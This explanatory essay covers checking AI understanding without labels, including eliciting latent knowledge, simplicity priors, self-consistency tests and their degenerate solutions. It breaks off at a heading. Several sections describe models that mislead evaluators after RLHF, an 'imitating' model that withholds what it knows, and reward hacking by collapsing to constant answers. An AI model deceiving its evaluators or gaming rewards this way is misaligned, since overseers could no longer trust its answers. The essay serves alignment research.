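# Checking whether an AI system understands without labelled data, and the trivial systems that pass

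## What is being checked, and why labels run out

People usually test whether an AI system understands a subject by asking it questions and measuring the share of its answers that match the right answers somebody has written down. In machine learning, a *label* is the right answer to an example, supplied from outside the system. Training algorithms adjust a system until its outputs match the labels, and evaluators then use labels to check whether the adjustment worked.

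A small number of researchers have studied how much of this one can do without labels. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, both researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), worked on the theory, and other groups have tried related methods on language models. Without labels, their criteria have to rely on how simple the system is, whether its answers agree with one another, or some mixture of the two. All of these criteria share a weakness, because a system that understands nothing can sometimes meet them perfectly.

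### Where the answer key fails

Experts get answers wrong. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and dropped 12. That is a high error rate for a careful answer key, but people could at least find and fix the errors.

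The harder cases are those in which nobody can find the errors in reasonable time. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical preprints written by an AI model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Reviewers may struggle to get through the rest. Machine checking helps less than one would hope. OpenAI published its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, with a translation into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify a proof. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen then showed that the Lean version does not correspond to the written paper, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does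 contain a solution, so it probably verifies a valid proof, but not the one in the paper.

Bad labels do the most damage in training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes how a language model can learn to copy mistakes in human demonstrations or to exploit flaws in human feedback. The second problem is worse because the errors are no longer random, since training pushes the model towards the answers that its judges assess wrongly.

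Nobody really knows how large this effect is. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. After this training, the rate at which human evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, examined the experiment's code and found that the stories in the reading task had been cut so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough text to settle the question. The reward model was given no story at all. Under those conditions, a system can learn little except how to sound persuasive. When the three researchers fixed the one setting they studied and used a newer model,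 accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

### Two questions that look like one

The question "Does it understand?" is too loose to test. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) offers a deliberately thin account that applies to machines as well as people. A system understands some property of a target when it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities in the target, stable links connect the model's terms to the target, and the system can derive its predictions from the model. Correct predictions that come from luck or rote memory do not count. On this account, an athlete who reliably catches a ball understands something about its flight, even without having studied physics. Understanding also comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe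 could predict Mars's position by interpolating between his observations, but Kepler understood more because he could derive the positions from an ellipse.

A simplified definition of understanding is enough here. A system understands a domain to the degree that it has a model of the domain and uses that model to answer. Both are necessary, because a lookup table of stored answers has no model, and a system with an excellent model may still answer from something else.

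Understanding, by the definition above, is separate from giving answers that a competent human would endorse. A chess engine understands a good deal about chess by that definition, but it cannot answer questions in English. A competent human here is someone who grasps the question and knows the relevant facts. The standard requires competence because actual people get tired, get fooled and face questions they don't know enough to judge.

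Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. Their example is a weather reporter that sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but none of sunshine. Asked whether the sun shone, it can honestly report its best guess and still be wrong. They also prove that in suitable environments, once a system is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Neither understanding nor honesty alone gives this guarantee.

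Even good answers in human terms may leave something out. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano gives the example of a system that reasons about novel tiny machines whose effects are unfamiliar to people. Translating the system's world model into human concepts discards much of the information, possibly the part people need to judge its plans.

### Alice and the two models

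Most of this literature is organised around an example from Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. A system is given video from the last few days and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. To make training data, the developers take footage from one period and have people answer questions about the period that followed. Each training example consists of a video, a question and a human's answer, which is the label.

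Suppose training succeeds and the system can predict events well. It has what Christiano calls a world model, a part that represents what is happening and what will happen. There are still at least two ways in which it could be producing its answers. The *honest model* looks up the matter in its world model and translates what it finds there into language. The *imitating model* has the same world model, which includes the people who write the labels, and it answers by predicting what those people would say. (Christiano's own names are the "intended" and the "instrumental" model. Hubinger, in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, writes f+ and f− for the two ways of getting from the world model to an answer.)

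Suppose someone is going to blackmail Alice tomorrow. The world model can predict this, but nothing a human observer sees will reveal it.

| Question | What happens | Human's answer | Honest model | Imitating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Alice take the train home? | She does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Will someone blackmail Alice? | Someone does, out of sight | No | Yes | No |

The two models give the same answer to the first question and to every other question that the human gets right. They differ only on the second, which is the kind of question we most want answered. The imitating model does not lack understanding here, because its world model includes the blackmail, but it omits this from its answer.

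Collecting better labels only partly solves the problem. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano considers training only on questions that people can answer reliably. Every row of the table then looks like the first one, and both models score perfectly, so the training data give no reason to expect one over the other. If some blackmail cases slip in with the human's mistaken "no" as the label, the honest model scores worse than the other. More careful labelling, with more cameras and more investigators, can expose a model that imitates a careless observer, but a model that imitates the careful investigators would pass.

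The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a starker example, with a diamond on a pedestal. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it knows when its developers cannot check.) In two possible worlds the camera will show the diamond in its place, but in the second the diamond is gone. The imitating model answers "yes, still there" in both worlds, while the honest model answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. Friedl and colleagues use the example of code review. A system trained on programs that an engineer has accurately labelled correct or faulty may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's judgement. Only programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice will distinguish the two.

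Friedl and colleagues state this as two theorems. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, then every system that performs optimally under that training objective is the imitating one. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the result may still be the imitating model, provided the training method does not favour any system over others that perform equally well. The second theorem gives no probability for that outcome. A criterion such as simplicity could remove the theorem's condition, because it favours some equally accurate systems over others.

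### Description length and the simplicity prior

To say that one model is simpler than another, one needs a measure. The usual one is *description length*, the number of bits it takes to specify the model in some fixed language. A *simplicity prior* is a probability distribution over models that favours short descriptions, and in its standard form each extra bit halves a model's probability. Writing L(M) for the description length of model M:

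P(M) is proportional to 2^(−L(M))

Each extra bit a model needs halves its probability before anyone looks at the data. A model that needs 110 bits is therefore 2^10 = 1,024 times less probable than one that needs 100.

Data can overcome the longer model's handicap. Suppose the longer model predicts a yes-or-no label with certainty and the shorter one can only guess at random. Each such label doubles the odds in favour of the longer model, so ten of them cancel the handicap. But the honest and the imitating model both predict every label in a clean training set, so the odds stay at their prior value however many labels of the same kind are added. This is why so much of the theoretical work goes into counting bits.

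The prior probably does not favour honesty. An honest model must contain rules for translating its world model into natural language, whereas an imitating model only has to find what the human will say, which the world model already contains. In Christiano's illustration, this difference is thousands of bits. Hubinger grants that a world model with humans in it contains a lot of natural language that the honest model might reuse, but he still treats the gap as a real problem because there are plausible cases where this fails.

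Simplicity is a more plausible sign of understanding. Freeborn uses the principle of minimum description length, which selects the hypothesis H with the smallest total L(H) + L(D | H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data D given that hypothesis. If the total is smaller than the number of bits needed to list the data directly, the hypothesis captures some pattern in the data. Freeborn regards such compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. An image classifier that identifies animals by their backgrounds also compresses its training data, but it has picked up the wrong regularity.

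How closely real neural networks follow this kind of prior is an open question. Very large networks often generalise well even though they could memorise their training data, and one hypothesis is that standard training methods tend to find simpler solutions. The bit counts in the theoretical proposals are best read as an idealisation of that tendency.

### Degenerate solutions

Someone with two clocks and no other source of the time can check them against each other. At least one is wrong if they disagree. If they agree for weeks, both are probably keeping time, although two clocks that both stopped at noon would also always agree. The stopped clocks are a *degenerate solution*, which is a system or a set of answers that fully meets a criterion but lacks what the criterion was meant to detect.

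Labels rule out the crudest trivial systems. A system that answers "yes" to everything fails a labelled test if the correct answers include a few "no"s, because the answer key stays the same whatever the system does. A criterion without labels compares the system's answers with each other or measures the system's size, and training can change both. A constant answer does well on both measures because it never contradicts itself and takes very few bits to specify.

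This happened when Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, without an answer key. The model produced 32 solutions to each problem. The most common final answer served as the label, and every solution that matched it earned a reward of 1. On each of three training sets, the model's accuracy on held-out competition problems roughly doubled at its peak, and on two of them it matched training with real answers. On the third, harder set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to print what looked like random text followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the problem. The reward depends only on whether the solutions agree, so giving the same answer to every problem earns the maximum.

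Later work finds the same weakness to varying degrees. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a smaller general-purpose model trained by majority vote on science questions improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Only models specialised in mathematics did well from such rewards, and Shafayat and colleagues' model, which was one of these, still broke down after long training. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses training on a single problem and shows that the model settles on whichever answer was in the majority at the start, which locks in the error if that answer was wrong. A bonus for rare answers can prevent this, but whether a fixed bonus does so depends on whether it is added before or after the training algorithm rescales the rewards. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it "remains unsettled" when label-free training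 works at all.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest ending training before the collapse. They use a small validation set with correct answers to decide when to stop, so the method still needs labels, and none are available for questions like the one about Alice.

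## Tests that look only at a system's answers

The simplest way to test a system for understanding is to ask it questions and read its answers without looking at how it produces them. A trivial system can pass such a test if it is large enough to store every answer in advance, but a very small one can also pass by giving the same answer to every question.

### A table of stored answers

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and with a person. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass without thinking.

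Suppose the test lasts an hour. Only a finite number of typed conversations fit into an hour, and in some of them one side makes sense from beginning to end. Block imagines programmers who write all of these down and store them in a machine. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends back its next line.

The replies of Block's machine are as good as the programmers could make them, but he rates its intelligence no higher than a toaster's. The machine only matches strings of text and has no model of the things it talks about, which makes it a degenerate solution to the conversation test. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it, so behaviour alone can never show whether a system is intelligent.

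Block knew that nobody could build this machine. His claim was about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be possible in principle. People testing an actual system can ask for more than that, because its memory is limited.

### How big the table would have to be

In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque challenged John Searle's Chinese Room with an argument about the size of the rule book it requires. In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following the rules in this book. Searle held that the person could give perfect answers, and even memorise the book, without understanding any Chinese.

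Levesque's summation room is a version of the Chinese room that uses arithmetic instead of Chinese. A person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return the total of each list with the help of a book. A table with one entry for each possible list would not fit in the room. Each number can take 10^10 values (if leading zeros count), so the table would need (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The book must therefore contain something other than a list of answers. The obvious short book explains how to add digits column by column and carry, and someone who memorises it has learned to add.

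This argument works well for addition because we know what the short methods look like. It is less clear that every short book for Chinese conversation would teach its reader Chinese. Searle could also reply that a person can move digits around by rule without knowing that they stand for quantities. But Levesque shows that the person in the summation room can't just be looking up the answers.

The same arithmetic applies to Block's machine. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, which is surely too few. The machine needs a reply for every possible history of the conversation, so after n turns it needs 1,000^n entries. By turn 27 this is 10^81, which is more than the number of atoms. With a million possible remarks per turn, the table passes that number at turn 14. Most people would complete 14 turns well within Block's hour.

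The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this to defend Turing's test. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he accepts Block's point that passing the test does not strictly entail intelligence, but proposes to settle for statistical proof. He takes the idea from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, in which one party becomes confident of a claim by posing challenges that the other could not have prepared for. A machine whose memory is far too small for the table cannot have stored replies to most of what a judge might say, so its chance of getting through a long conversation is tiny. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber asks how long a memorising machine could sustain a conversation under the laws of physics. He takes into account the time a signal needs to reach the stored reply, and concludes that the limit is too short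 for the exchange to count as a Turing test.

Block and Shieber can both be right. Block's machine shows that giving good answers is different from understanding, even though, as Shieber shows, we will never meet a machine that works the way Block's does.

How much a size limit rules out depends heavily on the subject. A table for adding two five-digit numbers has 10^10 entries. Each total is below 200,000 and fits in 18 bits, so the table takes 1.8 × 10^11 bits, or about 22.5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap laptop. A system of that size could therefore add five-digit numbers perfectly by storing every answer, but it could not handle Levesque's lists that way. A size limit also rules out stored answers only if the questions are unpredictable, because a table that covers the 500 questions of a published exam is tiny, however large the subject is.

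Even where the size limit rules out a table, it only establishes that the system uses some method shorter than a list of answers. That method might be wrong in places. For example, a program could add correctly except when the first number on the list is 7,777,777,777, and return zero then. It would be barely longer than a correct program, and a random list would expose the error about once in ten billion tries. Size also doesn't distinguish the honest model from the imitating model, since both are compact. Systems too small to understand anything also meet an upper limit on size.

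### Random questions and ridiculous answers

A table that covers only part of a subject is a more realistic worry than one that covers all of it. If it covers 90% of the questions, it will answer ten random questions without a miss about 35% of the time, but 100 only about once in 38,000 attempts. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) use this observation to build a general procedure for testing whether a person or a machine understands a subject.

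Their position is nearly the opposite of Block's. They follow the pragmatist tradition, which holds that a concept has no content beyond its practical consequences. If all the behavioural evidence supports the claim that a system understands, they accept the claim and see nothing to gain from looking inside the system. By this standard, Block's machine would understand conversation.

Their definition starts with a *scope*, which is a set of questions together with a probability distribution over them. The distribution can reflect how common, important or difficult the questions are. A scoring function S gives each answer a mark between 0 and 1, and an answer with a mark of 0 counts as ridiculous. A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

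average of S over the scope ≥ PG

probability that S = 0 ≤ RID

PG is the passing grade, for example 0.7. RID is the highest tolerable rate of ridiculous answers, and it should be very small. One way to set it is to require a 95% chance that the system answers 100 questions without saying anything ridiculous. This means (1 − RID)^100 ≥ 0.95, so RID can be at most about 0.0005, or one answer in 2,000.

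The passing grade and the limit on ridiculous answers each catch systems that the other would let through. "I don't know" is an allowed answer, and it deserves a high mark when the question is whether P equals NP, which is unsolved, and a very low one when the question is 1 + 1. In a scope where "I don't know" usually earns a low mark but not zero, a system that always gives that answer is never ridiculous but falls short of the passing grade. A system that gives brilliant answers 99% of the time and ridiculous ones 1% of the time has an excellent average, but its rate of ridiculous answers is twenty times the limit. Leyton-Brown and Shoham do not require a rate of exactly zero, partly because no finite number of questions could establish it and partly because people who understand a subject also have occasional lapses.

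The number of questions needed depends mostly on RID. If a system's true rate of ridiculous answers is r, the chance of seeing none in n random questions is (1 − r)^n. To be 95% confident that r is below 0.0005, the tester needs about 6,000 questions with no ridiculous answers, which brings this chance down to 5%. After 1,000 such questions, the tester can only say that r is probably below 0.003. The test becomes much longer if the system gives any ridiculous answers. With three in 10,000 questions, the upper limit on r is still about 0.0009, so the system does not yet pass. It passes if it reaches 100,000 questions without giving another.

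The average mark is much easier to estimate. A system that averages 0.9 on 100 questions very likely has a true average above 0.81, which is higher than a passing grade of 0.7. As a rule of thumb, Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 1,000 questions to estimate the average and 10,000 to check for ridiculous answers. These figures hold for a scope of any size, even an infinite one, as long as the tester draws the questions independently.

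#### What an explanation is worth

Teachers ask pupils to explain their answers because a good explanation covers questions the teacher did not ask. Leyton-Brown and Shoham quantify this benefit. Suppose a system states the procedure it used, which applies to a fraction p of the scope. The tester works out the procedure's mark and then draws further questions only from the remaining 1 − p. The uncertainty about the whole scope is multiplied by 1 − p. To get the same precision without the explanation, the tester would need between 1/(1 − p) and 1/(1 − p)² times as many questions.

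In the paper's example, half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature. Once the system has given its procedure for multiplication, each literature question is worth about four ordinary questions for estimating the average mark, and about two for estimating the rate of ridiculous answers.

This generously assumes that the system really used the procedure it stated and would apply it reliably to every question the procedure covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept only unambiguous procedures, such as program code, an equation or a specified table, because plausible prose can be worthless. They show this with a ChatGPT session from November 2023. In their example, event B happens during event A, while event C starts after A starts and ends before B ends. These facts don't settle whether B or C started first, but ChatGPT gave one definite order and, when challenged, a different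 one, each with a confident explanation. They conclude from the failings of such systems that the language models of the time did not understand any nontrivial subject. That may well have been true, but they never ran their own 10,000-question test on any of those models.

#### Who gives the marks

A tester can calculate how many questions to ask, but every answer still has to be marked. Leyton-Brown and Shoham say that a person will usually have to do this, at $5 to $50 per answer. At $10 each, marking 10,000 answers costs $100,000, and the tester has to pay again whenever the model or the set of questions changes. They mention that the system could mark its own answers, but call this a "tenuous assumption".

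For the questions that matter most here, the main difficulty is judges' mistakes rather than money. A judge who never sees Alice's blackmailer will mark the honest model's true "yes" as wrong. If that answer seems absurd, the judge may even give it a zero, and a test that tolerates only one ridiculous answer in 2,000 will fail a system that honestly reports a few surprising truths. Judges can sometimes recognise an absurd answer without knowing the right one, which helps them catch crude failures such as random text, but not mistakes they share with the system.

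Explanations help somewhat more, because people can often check a procedure even when they could not have found the answer themselves. But someone must still be able to tell whether the procedure is correct.

### Letting a model mark its own work

If human markers are the bottleneck, the model can do the marking. In a generator-evaluator test, the model produces something meant to have a certain property, such as being a haiku, then judges in a separate conversation whether the result has that property. A model that understands haiku should accept the ones it wrote.

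*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses such tests alongside conventional labelled ones. It starts with why exams work for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand what a haiku is, but people make only a few of these mistakes. Somebody who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

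An interpretation of a concept is a function f that classifies each possible string as a valid or invalid instance, and f* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions such that any human who interprets all of them correctly must hold f*. A language model might misunderstand in ways that no human does, so it can pass the keystone and still have an interpretation different from f*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake Potemkin villages. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, writes a verse that does not follow it, and, when asked, correctly says that its own words do not rhyme.

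#### With labels

To measure how common this is, the researchers tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The keystone was a correct definition of the concept. Each model then had to classify examples, generate new ones under constraints and edit existing ones. Labels came from the researchers, economics doctoral students and psychologists, and from automatic checks for the game theory problems.

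The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still got 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. The reported failure rate for classification is 0.55, but that scale doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1, so the models misclassified about 27% of the examples.

The human labels are also open to some doubt here. For the psychological biases, three psychologists voted on whether the writer of a Reddit post showed, for example, naive cynicism. Classification looked worst in this domain, with rates between 0.62 and 0.82, but some of that may be reasonable disagreement with the majority of three people. Game theory has clearer answers, and DeepSeek-R1's rate there was only 0.18. But two models failed every game theory generation task, and the labels are unlikely to explain that.

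#### Without labels

The study has two automated tests. The simpler one measures what Mancoridis and colleagues call incoherence. A model generates five examples and five non-examples of each concept, and is then asked whether each one is an example. Nobody needs to know the right answer, because the researchers only count how often the model's judgement contradicts what it was asked to generate. They again double the rate so that 1 corresponds to guessing. The average across nine models was 0.22, so about 11% of the judgements were contradictory.

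The other version gives what the paper describes as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If the model answers correctly, it writes five new questions on the same concept, answers them and grades its own answers. It also rewrites each answer to include a subtle error and grades the result. The model should accept the original answers and reject the altered ones.

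In one example, Claude writes a question about two people at a family reunion. One person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude answers that the two people are third cousins, then grades this answer as incorrect. The answer is right, so the mistake is in the grading. Whenever a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection is wrong, so the model has made a mistake. The test misses the cases where the model accepts a wrong answer, so the measured rate of misunderstanding should be a lower bound on the real rate.

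The average came to 0.62 on the doubled scale, or about 31% of the judgements. This is high, but it probably includes more than misunderstanding. The model may fail to plant a real error, in which case it is right to accept the altered answer, but the test still counts a contradiction. The test also counts a slip in a long calculation as much as a confused idea of the concept. It still depends on labels, because the exam's answer key decides which questions enter the test, whereas the incoherence test uses none.

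The table shows the rates for classification, incoherence and the lower bound for the seven models that were run on all the tests. A rate of 0 means no failures, and a rate of 1 is equivalent to guessing.

| Model | Classification, with labels | Incoherence, no labels | Lower bound, self-graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
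| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

The two automated measures disagree. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o contradicted themselves far more than the others on incoherence but were among the best on the lower bound, and Gemini 2.0 did the reverse. Incoherence also looks like a poor guide to how models score against the human labels. Qwen2-VL rarely contradicted itself but did worst on classification, while Claude 3.5, which often contradicted itself, was near the top on classification and made the fewest mistakes in generation. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, and all of them are now old. Part of the explanation may be that a model chooses its own examples for the incoherence measure, so one that sticks to textbook cases gets an easier test.

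#### Consistent models that make more mistakes

Models now commonly review their own work, as when a coding agent writes a change and then inspects it for bugs. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked whether more self-consistent models are also more reliable in such roles. They built twelve generator-evaluator tests and ran them on ten models with 491 concepts, for 3,951 test instances in total. In two of the tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct, then solves the rewritten question. Four concern answers with good, bad or incomplete reasoning, and six concern examples and properties of a concept.

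Guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, so they correct for chance. If the agreement rate is C and guessing would give p, the corrected score is

(C − p) / (1 − p)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. When the models generated a valid example of a concept, they later accepted it 94% of the time, for a corrected score of 0.89. The weakest result came from a test in which the model gives a correct answer with a key step missing from its reasoning and then has to say whether the reasoning is incomplete. The models recognised the gap only 46% of the time, slightly less often than a coin would.

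Nobody has to label the generated items, but for multiple-choice sources, Mancoridis and Hitzig use answer keys to exclude every question that the model originally got wrong. The scores therefore measure consistency on material where the model already looks competent.

They then compared consistency with how often each model repeated 215 medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, such as failing to follow up on a patient's fainting episode. They calculated this rate separately for each of 49 medical concepts. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjustment for accuracy on medical exam questions. In their regression, a 0.1 increase in the consistency score was associated with roughly 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

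This result comes from comparing at most ten models with each other. Once the analysis allows for each model's overall level, consistency no longer predicts which concepts a model will get wrong (p = 0.66). The relationship also weakens substantially without the test on incomplete reasoning. The safest reading is that consistency did not indicate reliability in this setting. It is much less certain that consistency indicates unreliability. One possible reason for the pattern is that some models are more inclined to say "yes".

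### The judge that always says yes

A system can also pass this kind of test by giving the same answer every time, which is the problem that spoiled the majority-vote training. An evaluator that answers "yes" to every question will approve all its own work. It doesn't need a lookup table like Block's, which would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

An early language model did something very similar by accident. In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) trained several models to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. They then changed the input without changing its meaning, either by swapping the order of the two sentences or by replacing the colon after the words "Sentence 1" with brackets, and measured how often each model's prediction stayed the same. On one dataset, a small version of the model ELECTRA scored 100% for both changes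 because it had learned to call every pair equivalent.

A system that ignored its input and called every pair of sentences equivalent was 68.4% accurate, which is the share of equivalent pairs in the data, and 100% consistent when the sentences changed places. The human annotators, who worked through a small sample, scored lower on both, at 59.3% and 91.9%. The system's failure shows in its accuracy on the pairs that are not equivalent, which is zero, but not in its overall accuracy, even though that figure also uses labels.

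Rewording questions cannot catch a model that always gives the same answer. A rewording that preserves a question's meaning also preserves its right answer, so a constant answer always counts as consistent. Tests that use better paraphrases have the same weakness. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) had GPT-3.5 translate or rephrase questions itself and compared its answers to the two versions. In their illustration, the model names Marrakesh as Morocco's capital in English and Marrakesch in German. These answers agree, but both are wrong, because the capital is Rabat. Ohmer and colleagues also found many cases where the answers to the two versions disagreed.

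#### Items that should get a "no"

A test can catch a judge that always says "yes" by including items for which the right response is "no". If a fraction q of the items call for a "no", this judge agrees with itself on only a fraction 1 − q of the items. With an even split it scores 50%, which is no better than guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues include such items in both of their automated tests. Half of the items in the incoherence test are deliberate non-examples, and the lower bound includes answers with planted errors. The always-yes judge gets a failure rate of 1, the worst possible without systematic contradiction.

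The wording of the question matters as much as the items. Mancoridis and Hitzig also have the model generate non-examples, but in the evaluation prompt they ask whether the item is an *invalid* example of the concept, so the consistent response is again "yes". The same is true of all ten of their tests that require a yes-or-no judgement, including those with deliberately flawed reasoning and false attributes. An evaluator that always said "yes" would therefore get a perfect score on all of them. Their correction for chance does not prevent this, because it assumes that an uninformed judge answers at random.

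None of the ten models always agreed, or they would not have missed so many gaps in their own reasoning. But a milder tendency to agree would inflate a model's score, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge not having separated this tendency from real consistency. Their two multiple-choice tests are harder to pass by agreeing, since the model has to pick the option that its own rewriting was supposed to make correct. In the medical sample, corrected agreement on these tests was 0.47 and 0.61, lower than on every yes-or-no test except the one about incomplete reasoning. That fits a general lean towards "yes", although rewriting a question correctly is also difficult. The simplest fix would be to ask "Is this a valid example?" about every item and expect a "no" for half of them.

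#### What still gets through

A trivial system can still pass a test that also asks for non-examples, though it has to be slightly larger. It could answer "apple" whenever it is asked for an example of any concept, and "stone" whenever it is asked for a non-example. When it judges answers, it accepts "apple" and rejects "stone". It then agrees with itself every time, even on a test with equal numbers of examples and non-examples, without understanding any of the concepts.

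A system that wrongly treats haiku as having lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables also passes. It writes poems in that pattern, accepts them as haiku and rejects ordinary three-line prose. It has a model of a poetic form, but that form is not haiku. The lower bound of Mancoridis and colleagues allows for such cases by design, because it doesn't count errors that the generator and the evaluator share. A low score on their test therefore cannot establish that a model understands.

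Testing a system on items it did not produce exposes both failures. For example, a tester can remove a syllable from half of a set of real haiku and ask the system which poems are intact. The word-matching system has no prepared response to these poems, and the system that treats 5-8-5 as the correct pattern rejects the intact ones. But the tester has to know what a haiku is to prepare the items, so they are in effect labelled data.

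Software engineers partly get around this with *metamorphic testing*. The tester does not know the right answer but does know how it should change when the question changes. In Levesque's summation room, for example, adding 10 to one of the twenty numbers must raise the total by 10. A tester who cannot add twenty ten-digit numbers can still check that. A system that always gives the same answer fails immediately, and so does a table with random errors. A system that always returns the correct total plus 3 passes every such check, though the tester would need only one list with a known total to catch it.

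## Making honest answers cheap by requiring two answers to agree

A simplicity prior probably favours the imitating model over the honest one, so in 2021 Christiano proposed changing the prior. He would build one system that gives both an imitating answer and an honest one, require the two to agree wherever people are reliable, and count description length so that the agreement offsets the extra bits needed for honesty. He presented this as work in progress and thought the details were unlikely to hold up.

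### Why honesty costs more

Christiano illustrates the problem with round numbers. The world model takes N bits, where N is about a trillion. The rules for translating it honestly into language take another 10,000 bits, while finding the part of the world model that predicts a human's answer takes only 1,000. The honest model therefore needs N + 10,000 bits and the imitating model N + 1,000. The 9,000-bit difference makes the imitating model 2^9,000 times more probable.

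Much of the honest model's extra length is redundant, because a world model that can predict what people say must already capture what their words mean. Christiano wants to specify language first and use it to shorten the description of the people. A system that includes the meanings of "train" and "home" needs less extra information to predict what a well-informed person will say about Alice's journey.

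### Two heads, drawn in two stages

A *head* is one of several outputs that share most of a model's computation. Christiano's system has an honest head and an imitating head on top of the same world model, so it gives both kinds of answer to every question.

The developers also need a set of training questions that people have answered correctly. On these questions the two heads should give the same answer, which is the *agreement condition*. Now imagine drawing the system's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, at random:

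1. Draw both heads and part of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions.
2. Draw the rest of the world model, including the human model. If the heads disagree on the training questions, throw this second draw away and try again with the same heads. Stop when they agree.

Training then looks for the parameters that were most likely to produce the labels under this procedure. Nobody could actually do the redrawing, since it would take around 2^10,000 attempts in Christiano's example. The procedure only defines a prior, and a practical training method would have to approximate it.

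The redrawing shortens the correct human model's effective description by ruling out other versions. Suppose a human model takes 20 bits, so that there are about a million equally probable versions and the correct one has probability 2^(−20). If only one version in 1,024 makes the heads agree, about a thousand versions remain, and the correct one now has probability 2^(−10). Its effective description length has fallen from 20 bits to 10. In general, if a fraction 2^(−k) of the second-stage draws pass, the effective description length of each passing draw falls by k bits.

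Doing this in a separate stage matters because it can change how the surviving systems rank. If one drew all the parameters at once and kept only the systems whose heads agreed, every surviving system's probability would rise by the same factor, so their ranking would stay the same. With two stages, the factor depends on the heads drawn in the first stage. Two imitating heads agree whatever the human model looks like, so requiring agreement does not raise their probability. An honest head and an imitating head agree only if the human model describes someone who uses language correctly. Few random human models do, so requiring agreement raises the probability of surviving systems with this pair a lot.

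One reader of *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* suspected that the construction was equivalent to sampling one head and copying it. Hubinger replied that the first stage specifies a condition, the second stage must satisfy it, and only specifying it takes bits. The reader came to accept the mechanism but still did not see why the reduction in bits should be large enough, and was content to leave that open.

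### The bit count

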